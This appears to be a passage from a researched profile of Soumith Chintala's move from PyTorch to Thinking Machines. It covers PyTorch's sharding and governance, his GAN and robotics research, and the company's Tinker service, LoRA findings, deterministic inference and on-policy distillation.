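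At any moment, a GPU therefore needs room for its own share of the model plus roughly one complete unit. This method requires about 50% more communication than keeping a full copy of the model on each GPU. PyTorch avoids much of the resulting delay by fetching the next unit's parameters while the GPU is still working on the current one. In a test on a 175-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues found that this prefetching made training about 18% faster when used on the backward pass.

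They trained that model on 128 to 512 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The GPUs reached about 55% to 60% of their maximum theoretical speed, and in most cases the total speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs. However, a run on 128 GPUs with a larger batch of examples filled all 80 gigabytes and slowed down considerably. At 16 bytes per parameter, each GPU's share of the model was only about 22 gigabytes, so other data must have taken up most of the memory. The minimum of fourteen GPUs for a smaller model is so optimistic because it leaves out this other data.

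Sharding alone becomes less efficient on very large clusters, because communication takes longer with more GPUs. *TorchTitan* (2024), a paper on a PyTorch system for pre-training language models, says that sharding alone is often enough for up to about 512 GPUs. Beyond that, engineers combine sharding with tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share the arithmetic within a layer, and pipeline parallelism, in which different GPUs handle different layers. Tensor parallelism requires so much communication that engineers usually keep it within one machine, where the links between GPUs are fastest. In the Latent Space interview, Chintala singled out Nvidia's links as what set it apart from other chipmakers.

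Sharding is probably the part of PyTorch most relevant to a company that trains its own large models, but it is not mainly Chintala's work. Work by Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft inspired the design. According to PyTorch's announcement, the first version also borrowed heavily from FairScale, a separate library. Zhao and colleagues' paper has 18 authors, and Chintala is not one of them. He had stepped down from PyTorch in 2020 to work on robotics and came back in 2022, the year the first version appeared. The team has since replaced that version with FSDP2, according to Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO*.

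His background therefore suggests more strongly that he can judge and lead this kind of work than that he would do it himself at Thinking Machines. Judgement and leadership probably matter more for a CTO.

### The FAIR cluster and his research

Chintala has also worked on computing hardware for researchers. In his farewell, he says that he and Howard Mansell built the first FAIR cluster, a group of connected computers that researchers can use for large jobs. The Latent Space hosts mention that he was involved in FAIR's hardware decisions more generally.

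His best-known research is on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an early method of making realistic images. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces images from random numbers, and the other network tries to tell them from real ones. Both are meant to improve together, but the training often broke down.

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), Radford, Metz and Chintala tried many designs and found a set of rules that kept training stable in most cases. One important rule was to rescale the numbers passing between most of the layers, which helped stop the generator from producing the same image every time. They trained one such model on about three million pictures of bedrooms, and it generated recognisable new ones. Metz is almost certainly Luke Metz, who later co-founded Thinking Machines.

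Two years later, in *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) looked at why the training was so fragile. They argued that the usual way of measuring the difference between real and generated data can fail to show whether the generator is improving. In their simplest example, the real data lies on one vertical line and the generated data on another, parallel to it. The usual measure has the same value however far apart the lines are, and drops to zero only when they coincide. Their proposed measure equals the distance between the lines, so it falls steadily as the generator gets closer.

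In their experiments this made training more stable, and the reported error became a good guide to image quality. It required keeping one network's weights within a narrow range, which they did by a method they called "clearly terrible". *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) replaced that method within months with a penalty that worked much better. Developers have since largely moved on from GANs, so these papers have little direct bearing on language models. But both aim to make training more reliable and its problems easier to diagnose, which is also much of PyTorch's purpose.

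His robotics work is more recent. *On Bringing Robots Home* (Shafiullah, Rai et al., 2023) presents Dobb·E, a system for teaching household tasks to a robot. Most of the seven authors, including the lead authors, were at New York University, and Chintala was one of two from Meta. The team attached an iPhone to a $25 reacher-grabber, a stick for picking things up without bending down. Volunteers used it to record 13 hours of tasks, such as opening doors and drawers, in 22 New York homes.

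The researchers pre-trained a vision model on these recordings. To teach the robot a new task in a new home, a person demonstrated it for about five minutes, and the system then spent about 15 minutes adapting the model. Across 109 tasks in ten homes, the robot had an overall success rate of 81%. It succeeded at least half the time on 102 of the tasks. Strong shadows caused some failures, and the robot's limited strength, reach and battery life ruled out other tasks.

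Dobb·E relies on the same idea as fine-tuning a language model. Its vision model did at least 23% better than alternatives trained on much larger collections of internet data, so general training that resembled the final task helped a lot in this case. The team released its code, models, data and hardware designs for anyone to use.

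## How did Chintala run an open-source project, and why did he leave it?

Chintala ran PyTorch by holding firm on a few principles and letting maintainers decide most questions about their own parts of the code. In 2022 Meta handed the business side of the project to a foundation it shares with other companies, though Meta remained by far the largest contributor. He left Meta in November 2025 because, by his own account, he wanted to do something small and new and thought his colleagues could manage without him.

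### How he led the project

In *Growing open-source from Torch to PyTorch*, Chintala (2021) told users of the Julia programming language how he approached open-source projects. He thought a leader should be stubborn about a project's principles and flexible about everything else. PyTorch's main principle was ease of use, whatever technology that required. Some important members of the Torch community opposed the switch to Python, so he had to choose between bringing them along and leaving them behind.

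Chintala's team also focused on researchers at first, while Google, which was rumoured to have 10 to 30 times as many developers working on TensorFlow, tried to please everyone. His team was betting that researchers would keep inventing unusual models and need flexible tools, and he admitted that the bet could have failed. If the field had stuck for a decade with ResNets, a standard design for image models, a narrower framework would have served it better.

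When people asked Chintala how fast PyTorch was, he said it was more flexible and probably within 10% of the alternatives, even if he knew it was faster. He had seen the Torch team waste effort on other people's speed tests. He preferred to count the programs that used PyTorch and the papers that cited it, although these figures were about six months out of date. He claimed that the team never responded to speed comparisons, which is a little too strong, because the 2019 paper on PyTorch included one.

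To learn sooner than that what users needed, he read nearly everything they wrote. Within about two years, this meant reading about 500 notifications a day from GitHub, the website that hosts the code, and more than 50 forum posts. He was working 15-hour days and burning out. His colleague Edward Yang took over and built a process for deciding which problems mattered most, whereas in the first year the team had hoped to fix them all.

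Chintala's biggest compromise was accepting a rule that Facebook engineers had to "land" every change, meaning add it to the official code, in return for the staff and funding that came with the Caffe2 merger. In *Decisions and Pivots* (2022), he wrote that he made this decision himself, expecting it to cause friction with outside contributors for a few years. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, a study of who contributes to PyTorch, found the arrangement still in place in July 2024, about six years after the merger began.

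### Who could decide what

PyTorch's governance rules set out a hierarchy. Anyone may report a fault or propose a change. Module maintainers review and approve changes to one part of the software, such as the compiler. Core maintainers set the overall direction and can overrule module maintainers. The lead core maintainer, Chintala, appoints and removes core maintainers and settles questions they can't agree on. Programmers call this kind of post "benevolent dictator for life", but at PyTorch 75% of the core maintainers can vote to remove the lead.

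PyTorch's maintainers hold their positions as individuals and keep them if they change employers. Companies cannot buy a say in technical decisions, and an earlier version of the project's rules also prohibited them from doing so. Chintala wrote in a post for PyTorch (2022) that the newer rules put existing practice in writing and did not change how the team worked.

In practice, Meta had far more influence than any other employer. Yue and Nagle attribute about 71% of all changes up to 2024 to Meta's staff, 18% to other companies and 11% to everyone else. The landing rule added to this influence, since an outside maintainer could approve a change but only a Meta employee could trigger the final step. The rule existed because Meta ran its products directly from the newest version of PyTorch.

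### The move to a foundation

On 12 September 2022 Meta moved PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts large open-source projects. AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia joined Meta on the board. Meta and the Linux Foundation had discussed the move privately for more than two years, according to Yue and Nagle.

Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022) puts the foundation in charge of business matters and marketing, and leaves releases and technical direction to the maintainers. Meta therefore gave up sole control of the project's business decisions. It kept its engineers, who included many of the maintainers, and in July 2024 it still had its power to land changes.

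Business and technical decisions overlap more than the announcement suggests. The Linux Foundation told Yue and Nagle that companies brought the board disputes about support for particular chips. Before 2022, Meta could have dropped that support on its own.

This matters a lot to chipmakers. Suppose Intel spends a year making PyTorch run well on its chips. That work is useful only inside PyTorch, so if Meta drops support for those chips, Intel loses most of its investment. Economists call this a hold-up problem, where a company invests less if a partner could later make its investment worthless. A company that only builds applications with PyTorch has less to fear, because it relies on commands that all users need and the licence lets it keep using the code whatever Meta does.

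Yue and Nagle tested this idea on changes made by 4,138 people between April 2020 and September 2023. If hold-up had been a problem, chipmakers should have responded most to the foundation, and they did. A chipmaker's contributor had about a 10% chance of changing the code in any given month before the transition, and about a 20% chance after the announcement. For contributors from other outside companies, the chance fell from 12% to 11%. Yue and Nagle put the chipmakers' increase at 47%, but by their estimates, the monthly rate roughly doubled.

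OpenAI released ChatGPT within a few months of the announcement, and the excitement about AI might have caused the same increase. Yue and Nagle therefore looked at TensorFlow, which had no change of governance, and found no similar increase among chipmakers there. That makes hold-up the more likely explanation. Nvidia was an exception, as its contributions fell. It already dominated the market for AI chips, so Meta could hardly have dropped support for Nvidia's.

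These are the contributions of Meta and some of the best-known other companies over the whole period:

| Company | Main interest in PyTorch | Contributors | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Its own research and products | 1,402 | 52,851 |
| Nvidia | Chips | 65 | 4,028 |
| Google | Chips | 44 | 1,614 |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | 80 | 1,473 |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | 47 | 1,081 |
| Intel | Chips | 83 | 1,058 |
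| AMD | Chips | 29 | 695 |
| OpenAI | Its own research and products | 5 | 41 |

Rival laboratories contributed much less than chipmakers. Google contributed more than the others, but almost all its changes helped PyTorch run on Google's own chips. In the Linux Foundation's announcement (2022), Google also promised to keep investing in its own frameworks, TensorFlow and JAX. OpenAI made only 41 changes in three and a half years, but it helped indirectly, because PyTorch's compiler depends on Triton, OpenAI's open-source tool for writing fast GPU code. A laboratory that only wants to use PyTorch can do so for free, so it has little reason to contribute unless it needs something fixed.

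### His case for open source

In the 2024 Latent Space interview, Chintala called himself "irrationally interested" in open source and traced this to his childhood. He grew up in India, for part of that time without internet access, and free knowledge online later helped him learn faster. He kept returning to the example of a student in India with no money, who can't pay for a closed model but can download an open one and do something new with it, perhaps without understanding the licence.

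This argument applies better to PyTorch than to the largest models. A student can run PyTorch on a laptop, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs many expensive chips. The student still benefits from open models, mainly small ones or large ones that a company runs cheaply for others.

Chintala also argued that closed AI concentrates power in two or three companies whose staff live in a Silicon Valley bubble, with concerns most people don't share. If AI is to reflect what people want, he said, everyone should be able to use it and give feedback. He suggested that people who grew up trusting their society tend to think closed models are safer, while people who grew up distrusting their government prefer open ones. That may explain why people disagree, but it doesn't show who is right. A person from a corrupt country could still be wrong about whether publishing a dangerous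 model is safe.

His third argument was about neutrality between chipmakers. Meta doesn't sell chips or cloud computing, so it had no commercial reason to make PyTorch work best on one company's hardware. The team supported whatever hardware its users had. When many of them had Apple laptops with capable GPUs, it pressed Apple to assign engineers to the work, and Meta's own engineers helped. Chip companies still value this neutrality. In 2026 the CTO of yasp, a new member, told the PyTorch Foundation that developers shouldn't have to redesign a model whenever the hardware changes.

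Chintala admitted that a serious weakness of open models was how little feedback their developers got from users. OpenAI could see which of ChatGPT's answers people disliked and use this to improve the next model. People used open models through many separate apps, most of which had no feedback button. He guessed that open models together might be used nearly as much as OpenAI's, but that their developers got feedback on less than 1% of this use. They therefore kept fine-tuning on the same few public collections of human preferences.

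He proposed a central store for feedback, which a company such as Hugging Face, a popular host for open models, might fund. Volunteers would add feedback buttons to the apps, and researchers would filter out spam. He thought this could give open models a real chance against OpenAI, though probably not against Google, because of its huge audience. A company that both released its weights and ran the model for customers could collect some of this feedback itself, but he didn't discuss that.

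### Objections to his case

One objection is that the company behind an open project can stop paying for it. Chintala distinguished between open source that volunteers build in their spare time and open source that a large company pays for and gives away. He said volunteers could not feasibly do the second kind of work, so they could not easily replace the company if it left.

PyTorch is mostly of the second kind. Yue and Nagle found that Meta's participation rose during the six months before the foundation's launch and then fell sharply, and that a number of experienced Meta contributors left the project. They estimate that the decline cancelled out most of the gain from other companies. The PyTorch Foundation (2023) reported much stronger growth, with 39% more changes and 27% more contributors, but over only 90 days.

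Meta may have been planning to cut back anyway, so the foundation did not necessarily cause the fall. But the study suggests that sharing control and securing resources are different problems. The foundation made it harder for Meta to harm other companies' work on PyTorch, but it could not make Meta keep hundreds of engineers on the project.

Chintala defended Meta by arguing that openness served its interests. When Meta set up FAIR, the limits of AI were holding back its products, so any progress in the field would help, whoever owned it. PyTorch's position as a standard also saved Meta time. This argument works well for a company that makes its money from advertising, but is less convincing for one that sells models, because a free copy of a model may compete with the paid version. Chintala pointed out in the interview that OpenAI had stopped publishing its best work once language models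 became valuable.

If a company stops supporting open software, other people can continue from the last version. That is much harder with a model. A programmer who finds a fault in PyTorch can read the faulty lines, correct them and offer the correction to everyone. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can find a fault by reading them. Fine-tuning may correct the fault, but it may also change the model's behaviour elsewhere, and two people's fine-tuned versions are much harder to combine than two corrections to a program.

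Outsiders also can't easily rebuild a model. A speaker on *Episode 5* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast gives the example of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system that aims to be entirely free software. Training a model in a reasonable time takes GPUs, which need proprietary software to run, so Debian's volunteers can't reproduce the model on their own systems even if they have everything else.

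Chintala knew the comparison was loose. He said in the interview that no one even knows what "source" means for weights, and that he was really talking about openness in general. His argument about access still largely holds, since people can use weights they don't understand. His argument about trust holds less well, because open weights let people run a model without depending on its maker but don't let them check how it was made or what it might do.

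Chintala also invests outside open source. His website says he "rabidly" loves open source and open research, but it lists an investment in Anthropic, which keeps its main models' weights private. He says he mostly invests in friends' companies.

### The farewell letter

In his letter of 6 November 2025, Chintala writes that he took PyTorch "from nothing to 90%+ adoption in AI". Other estimates are lower, but they are older and cover only research. Meta said in 2022 that more than 80% of researchers who submitted work to major conferences used PyTorch, and Yue and Nagle cite almost 70% of research papers with published code. Chintala's figure may well be right for companies training large models, but it is best treated as a rough claim.

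His earlier break to work on robotics, from 2020 to 2022, ended when three of the people running PyTorch left. His "almost eight years" in charge probably exclude this break, since the project began in 2016. During the break, he gave the Julia talk in 2021 and published his retrospective in January 2022, and in both he still used "we" when discussing PyTorch's decisions.

He planned the second departure more carefully. He began discussing it with his manager, Aparna Ramani, in November 2024, around the time his daughter was born. By August 2025, during his parental leave, he had decided that seven colleagues were ready to take over, including Yang and Greg Chanan, who had been on the original team. They had handled difficult technical and personnel problems without asking him for help, and he found their plans for that autumn's PyTorch conference coherent. He added that other people with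 similar values could replace any of the seven who left.

Chintala said he left out of curiosity. He could have moved to another job at Meta, but he thought he would regret never trying anything outside the company. He did not want to spend decades on one project, as Guido van Rossum had with Python and Linus Torvalds had with Linux. He wrote that he needed to "do something small again", and that his next job would be new, uncomfortable and not something he fully understood yet.

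Chintala probably used "small" to refer to the number of people, since Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion. It had roughly 100 employees two months later. The letter supports this reading. He calls 2015 and 2016, when he was in a small group at FAIR, probably the most enjoyable years of his career. He also misses the early PyTorch conference, which felt like a family gathering with 300 people and has since grown to 3,000.

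The letter contains no complaint about Meta, but this is weak evidence that Chintala had none, because people rarely air grievances in a public farewell. He thanks Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Schroepfer, Meta's former CTO, for believing that open-sourcing was "a sound business strategy", and says he never needed to discuss this with them. So although he often defends open source on moral grounds, he also thinks it can be profitable. He doesn't explain in the letter how it would be profitable for a company without Meta's other income.

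He promised to stay involved in PyTorch, and he may still have formal power there. Fields reports in *PyTorch co-creator steps down from foundation, leaves Meta* that he gave up his role at the foundation. But PyTorch's list of maintainers, last updated on 14 April 2026, still names him as lead core maintainer three months after he became CTO of Thinking Machines, though it lists him as retired from the two modules he used to maintain. The foundation and the maintainers are separate, so both sources could be right. The list may also be out of date about his lead role, since he wrote in the letter that he would no longer impose his taste from the top.

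Chintala did not name Thinking Machines in the letter, but he thanked two people with links to it. One was his former mentor Andrew Tulloch, who had just left Thinking Machines for Meta. Chintala wrote that Tulloch's return alone made him optimistic about Meta. The other was Horace He, who had already moved from Meta to Thinking Machines. He had worked on PyTorch's compiler, according to the introduction to his talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations*. Chintala therefore had at least one former PyTorch colleague at the new company, and a former mentor who could tell him what it was like.

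## What was the company building before he became CTO?

Before Chintala joined in November 2025, Thinking Machines had launched Tinker, its service for fine-tuning other developers' open-weights models, and published four research posts. In February, Murati had committed the company to good infrastructure, customisable AI and open science. By the end of October it had acted on all three, but it had not released a model of its own.

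### The launch statement

Thinking Machines wrote on its website that it wanted to build its infrastructure "correctly for the long haul" instead of taking shortcuts. It also advertised for engineers who could run large computing clusters and keep them working when parts failed. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted the infrastructure passage on the day the company launched, so the passage predates Chintala's appointment.

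The company argued for customisable AI by saying that existing systems were good at programming and mathematics but hard for people to adapt to their own needs and values. It also said that only a few top laboratories knew how to train the best models, and that this limited both public debate and what people could do with AI.

Silicon Republic's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches AI start-up* (2025) quotes the company's open-science plan to publish technical blog posts, papers and code frequently, partly to "improve our own research culture". The company also offered to share code, datasets and model specifications with outside safety researchers. It did not say whether it would release the weights of its own models.

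The company also planned to build models that were among the best at science and programming, handled images as well as text, and worked alongside people instead of only on their own. In July 2025 Murati promised that its first product would include a significant open-source component.

### How Tinker works

Thinking Machines announced its first product, Tinker, on 1 October 2025, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*. A customer writes a short Python program on an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines does the heavy calculations on its own clusters, so the customer doesn't have to spread a large model over many GPUs.

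Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* has an example that teaches a model Pig Latin, a children's word game in which "banana split" becomes "anana-bay plit-say". The program works as follows:

1. The customer chooses a model by name and prepares seven example translations. The program splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and marks which ones belong to the answer, so that the model learns to produce the answers and not the questions.
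2. A function called forward_backward sends the examples to Tinker, which runs the model on them, measures its error and calculates the gradients. The weights don't change yet.
3. A second function, optim_step, uses the gradients to adjust the weights. The program repeats this step and the previous one six times.
4. A third function, sample, asks the fine-tuned model to translate "coffee break".
5. The customer can save the result with save_state, which stores everything needed to resume training later. It is quicker to save only what the model needs to produce text.

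The company warns that repeating the same seven examples is not a good way to train, and its sample results show why. The model translated "coffee break" into Pig Latin eight times and gave eight different answers, none of which exactly matched the correct one, "offee-cay eak-bray".

The second and third steps are the same backward pass and weight update that PyTorch performs. Tinker's customers still decide what data to use, how to measure the error and when to update the weights. They can write their own measure of error in PyTorch, though this requires an extra forward pass. To move from a small model to a very large one, they change only the model's name in their code.

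The company schedules the work, divides it among GPUs and handles recovery from failures. According to *Tinker*, Thinking Machines' current product page for the service, if a GPU fails, Tinker restores the training run on working GPUs and tries again while the customer's program waits.

This division of work is a lot like PyTorch's, which also leaves researchers in control of training while hiding the details of the hardware. The company says in its documentation that Tinker is not "a magic black box". Its engineers settled on this design before Chintala arrived, so he can't have introduced it as an employee, but PyTorch may have influenced them, since some of them had helped build it.

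Sharing the computers has a small disadvantage for customers. Tinker does its training in cycles of about ten seconds, and a program that hasn't sent its next request by the start of a cycle has to wait for the following one. The company therefore advises customers to send each request before the previous result comes back.

Thinking Machines said four research groups had used Tinker before its launch. A Princeton team trained models to prove mathematical theorems, chemists at Stanford fine-tuned one to reason about chemistry, and a Berkeley group tested a method of training several AI agents together. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a model on problems in AI control, the study of how to use AI safely even if it might be working against its developers.

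Murati partly kept her promise of an open-source component. The company released the Tinker Cookbook, an open-source library of training programs that customers can read, change and run on the service. It did not release the system that runs the training on its GPUs, which is harder to build and which it charges customers to use. Customers can, however, download the weights they have trained and run the finished model elsewhere.

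### How LoRA makes fine-tuning cheaper

Tinker uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of new ones.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every one of them. LoRA instead adds a correction to the matrix, which it builds by multiplying two thin matrices together. If W is the original matrix, the model uses

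W′ = W + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is the rank. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A a single row, and each number in the correction is the product of one number from each, as in a multiplication table. A higher rank adds several such tables together, so the correction can be more complicated.

At Tinker's default rank of 32, B and A each hold 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 numbers, or about 262,000 together, which is 1.6% of the original matrix. The highest rank in the early documentation was 128, which brings the total to about a million. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero at first and training begins from the original model's behaviour.

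Most of the saving is in memory. The original weights don't change, so the GPUs don't have to store gradients or running averages for them. At 2 bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, plus a relatively small amount for the correction, instead of the 1.12 terabytes that full training needs.

LoRA also suits a company that serves many customers at once, because they can all share one copy of the original model, with a small separate correction for each. Thinking Machines gives this sharing as its reason for using LoRA. But SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) points out that LoRA often produces worse models than ordinary fine-tuning. If that were true of most customers' tasks, Tinker would be much less attractive.

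### When LoRA is good enough

John Schulman, the company's chief scientist, tested this in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which came out on 29 September 2025, two days before Tinker. His team fine-tuned Meta's Llama models and Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba using LoRA with ranks from 1 to 512, and compared the results with full fine-tuning. They used one set of training examples for following instructions and another for reasoning. The team tried a range of step sizes for each method, because a poorly chosen step size can make a method look bad.

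LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium sets of examples. On larger sets it started equally well, then fell behind once the correction had too few numbers to store what the examples contained. The company's documentation gives a rough rule that the correction should have at least as many numbers as the example answers have tokens. Based on Schulman's figures, Tinker's default rank gives an 8-billion-parameter model a correction of about 88 million numbers. That is enough for 175,000 answers of 500 tokens each, which is more than many customers are likely to have.

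How well LoRA works also depends on which parts of the model it corrects. Many researchers had applied it only to the attention layers, where a model relates each token to the others. Schulman's team got much better results by correcting the other layers, which hold most of the weights. The number of new weights doesn't explain this, because correcting the attention layers with 250 million new weights worked worse than correcting the other layers with 240 million.

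LoRA did best in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task and gets a reward if it succeeds. Even a rank of 1 matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Schulman attributes this to how little information each attempt provides. If an answer is marked only right or wrong, the model learns at most one bit from it. His team used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 correction to the 8-billion-parameter model had about 3 million numbers, more than enough to store that information.

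Schulman also calculated that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning. For each token, full fine-tuning uses each weight in a matrix about three times: once to run the model forward, once to pass the error backwards and once to find the weight's gradient. LoRA skips the third use for the original weights and does a little extra work on the new ones. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 32, LoRA needs about 34 million multiplications per token, or 68% of the 50 million needed for full fine-tuning.

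The company had a commercial interest in these results because it was about to sell a service that offered only LoRA. But Schulman also reports that LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning when the model processed many examples between updates, and that raising the rank didn't help. Outsiders can check the results by following *LoRA Without Regret*, the software company Hugging Face's instructions for repeating the experiments.

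Schulman found that the best step size for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, regardless of model size, but he could not explain why. The early Tinker documentation instead recommended 32 times for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 128 times for a 70-billion-parameter one. These numbers fit a theoretical formula that Schulman mentions but rejects because it doesn't match his experiments. Customers who followed the documentation may therefore have used steps that were far too large.

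### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Thinking Machines' research blog, *Connectionism*, lists three other posts from September and October 2025. The first, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, is the most clearly about infrastructure. Horace He, the engineer who had moved to the company from PyTorch, wrote it. The programmer Simon Willison calls the post the company's first public release.

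Language models normally choose each token partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always choose the most likely token. The same prompt should then produce the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers can still change the result slightly.

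Horace He showed that the unpredictable finishing times of the thousands of calculations a GPU runs at once are not the main reason the order varies, though many engineers thought they were. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, even though the GPU was doing many calculations at once. The operations that run a language model generally add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which calculations finish first.

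He found the cause in how companies serve many users. A server groups their requests into batches, and the fastest way to divide a sum depends on the size of the batch. When there are few requests, for example, the software may split one long sum among several parts of the GPU to keep them all busy. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

He solved this by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. In one operation, the usual method might split 1,000 items into four groups of 250 when four parts of the GPU are free, and into a different number of groups at other times. His version always uses groups of 256, so 1,000 items become three full groups and a last group of 232.

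To test it, he asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at zero temperature. Without the fix, he got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but 992 then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the fix, all 1,000 responses were the same.

The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test on one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the usual software and 55 seconds with the new version. Improving one operation reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the usual software. Horace He had not tried hard to make the new version fast, so other engineers could probably speed it up further.

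He also saw a use for the fix in reinforcement learning. Developers often use one program to produce a model's attempts and another to train it, and rounding can cause the two to calculate slightly different probabilities for each token. In an experiment on mathematics problems, training collapsed partway through when this mismatch was left uncorrected. Training went smoothly when the probabilities matched exactly, but also when a standard mathematical correction was used for the mismatch, so an exact match was not essential.

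The company released the code, which uses PyTorch, and other developers soon adopted it. Twelve days later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described the SGLang team's own version for its popular open-source program for running language models. Thinking Machines doesn't seem to have used the fix in Tinker at first. The eight different translations of "coffee break" came from a program with the temperature set to zero, and the company attributes them to batching in its documentation. It may have decided that speed mattered more to its customers.

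### Learning from a teacher's corrections

The other two posts are about training methods. Jeremy Bernstein's "Modular Manifolds" proposes a mathematical method for keeping a model's weights within certain limits during training. Kevin Lu's "On-Policy Distillation," from late October, is more closely connected to the company's product, Tinker, which he used to run the experiments.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. Usually the student learns to imitate text the teacher wrote. If it then makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it may fail to recover, because it hasn't seen examples of how to. In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts, but a single reward at the end doesn't identify which step went wrong.

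Lu's method combines the two. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores each token by how likely it would have been to write the same token at that point. For example, if the student gives a token a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 5%, the penalty is log(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3. If both give it 50%, there is no penalty. The teacher only has to read the answer, which takes much less computing than writing one.

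In his main experiment, Lu started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already trained on 400,000 worked solutions and scored 60% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. About 150 steps of his method raised the score to 70%. He estimated by extrapolation that ordinary imitation would have needed about 2 million examples to do as well. By that rough estimate, imitation would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computing as his method, depending on whether the computing used to write the example solutions is included.

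Lu did not invent the method, and he credits several earlier groups. Alibaba's Qwen team had already reported scoring 74.4% on the same competition with 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Lu's main contribution was to repeat this kind of result with tools anyone could use and publish the program in the Cookbook.

He then tried something closer to what a business customer might want, an assistant that knows a company's internal documents. He trained a Qwen model on Thinking Machines' own documents and tested both its knowledge of them and its ability to follow instructions:

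| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% general chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then Lu's method | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents had made the model much worse at following instructions, and mixing in ordinary conversations only partly prevented this. In the last stage, Lu used the original model as a teacher to restore the old behaviour. The trained model recovered nearly all of its ability to follow instructions and kept what it had learned about the company.

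One of Lu's results was unfavourable to Tinker. After training on the 400,000 worked solutions, a rank-32 LoRA model was 13% behind a fully fine-tuned one. Schulman's work would predict this, because the solutions probably contained far more tokens than a correction of that size can store. The gap shrank to 6% after on-policy distillation.

The method has since become common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Nvidia used a version of it to train Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teacher models. It also calls Lu's post the clearest practical explanation of why the method works.

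### Models and prices by January 2026

When Tinker launched, it was free, had a waiting list and offered only Llama and Qwen models. The company began charging in November, according to Beam (2026), a cloud computing company. SkillsMP's *Tinker Training Cost Calculator*, which copied the company's price list on 5 January 2026, has 15 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training, per million tokens | Writing text, per million tokens |
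|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta | 1 billion | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 8 billion | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Meta | 70 billion | $3.16 | $3.16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 120 billion | $0.52 | $0.44 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 235 billion | $2.04 | $1.70 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | $2.93 | $2.44 |

The company also charged a smaller amount for reading a prompt. At these prices, training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a million tokens of examples, repeated three times, cost $1.20. Reinforcement learning costs more because the customer also pays for the many attempts the model has to write.

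The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the most expensive of these six, although three of the others were larger. Those three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion, so it needs less arithmetic than the Llama model even though it takes up more memory.

Thinking Machines opened Tinker to everyone on 12 December 2025, a little over three weeks after the news that Chintala had joined. The company also added Kimi K2 Thinking and two Qwen models that accept images, according to its announcement, *Tinker*. Through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, customers could test a model while it was still training and connect it to their existing software.

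The company demonstrated the image models by fine-tuning the larger one, a Qwen model, to classify pictures and comparing it with DINOv2, a model that handles only images. The Qwen model did better when there were few labelled pictures to learn from. This is not very surprising, since it was much larger and had already learned the meaning of words like "sunflower".

Tinker's early documentation listed image input as a planned feature, so it probably wasn't Chintala's idea. It also listed full fine-tuning, but in January customers could still use only LoRA. Nine of the 15 models came from Chinese companies, four from Meta and two from OpenAI, and Thinking Machines still had none of its own to offer.

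## What has the company trained since January 2026, and on what computers?

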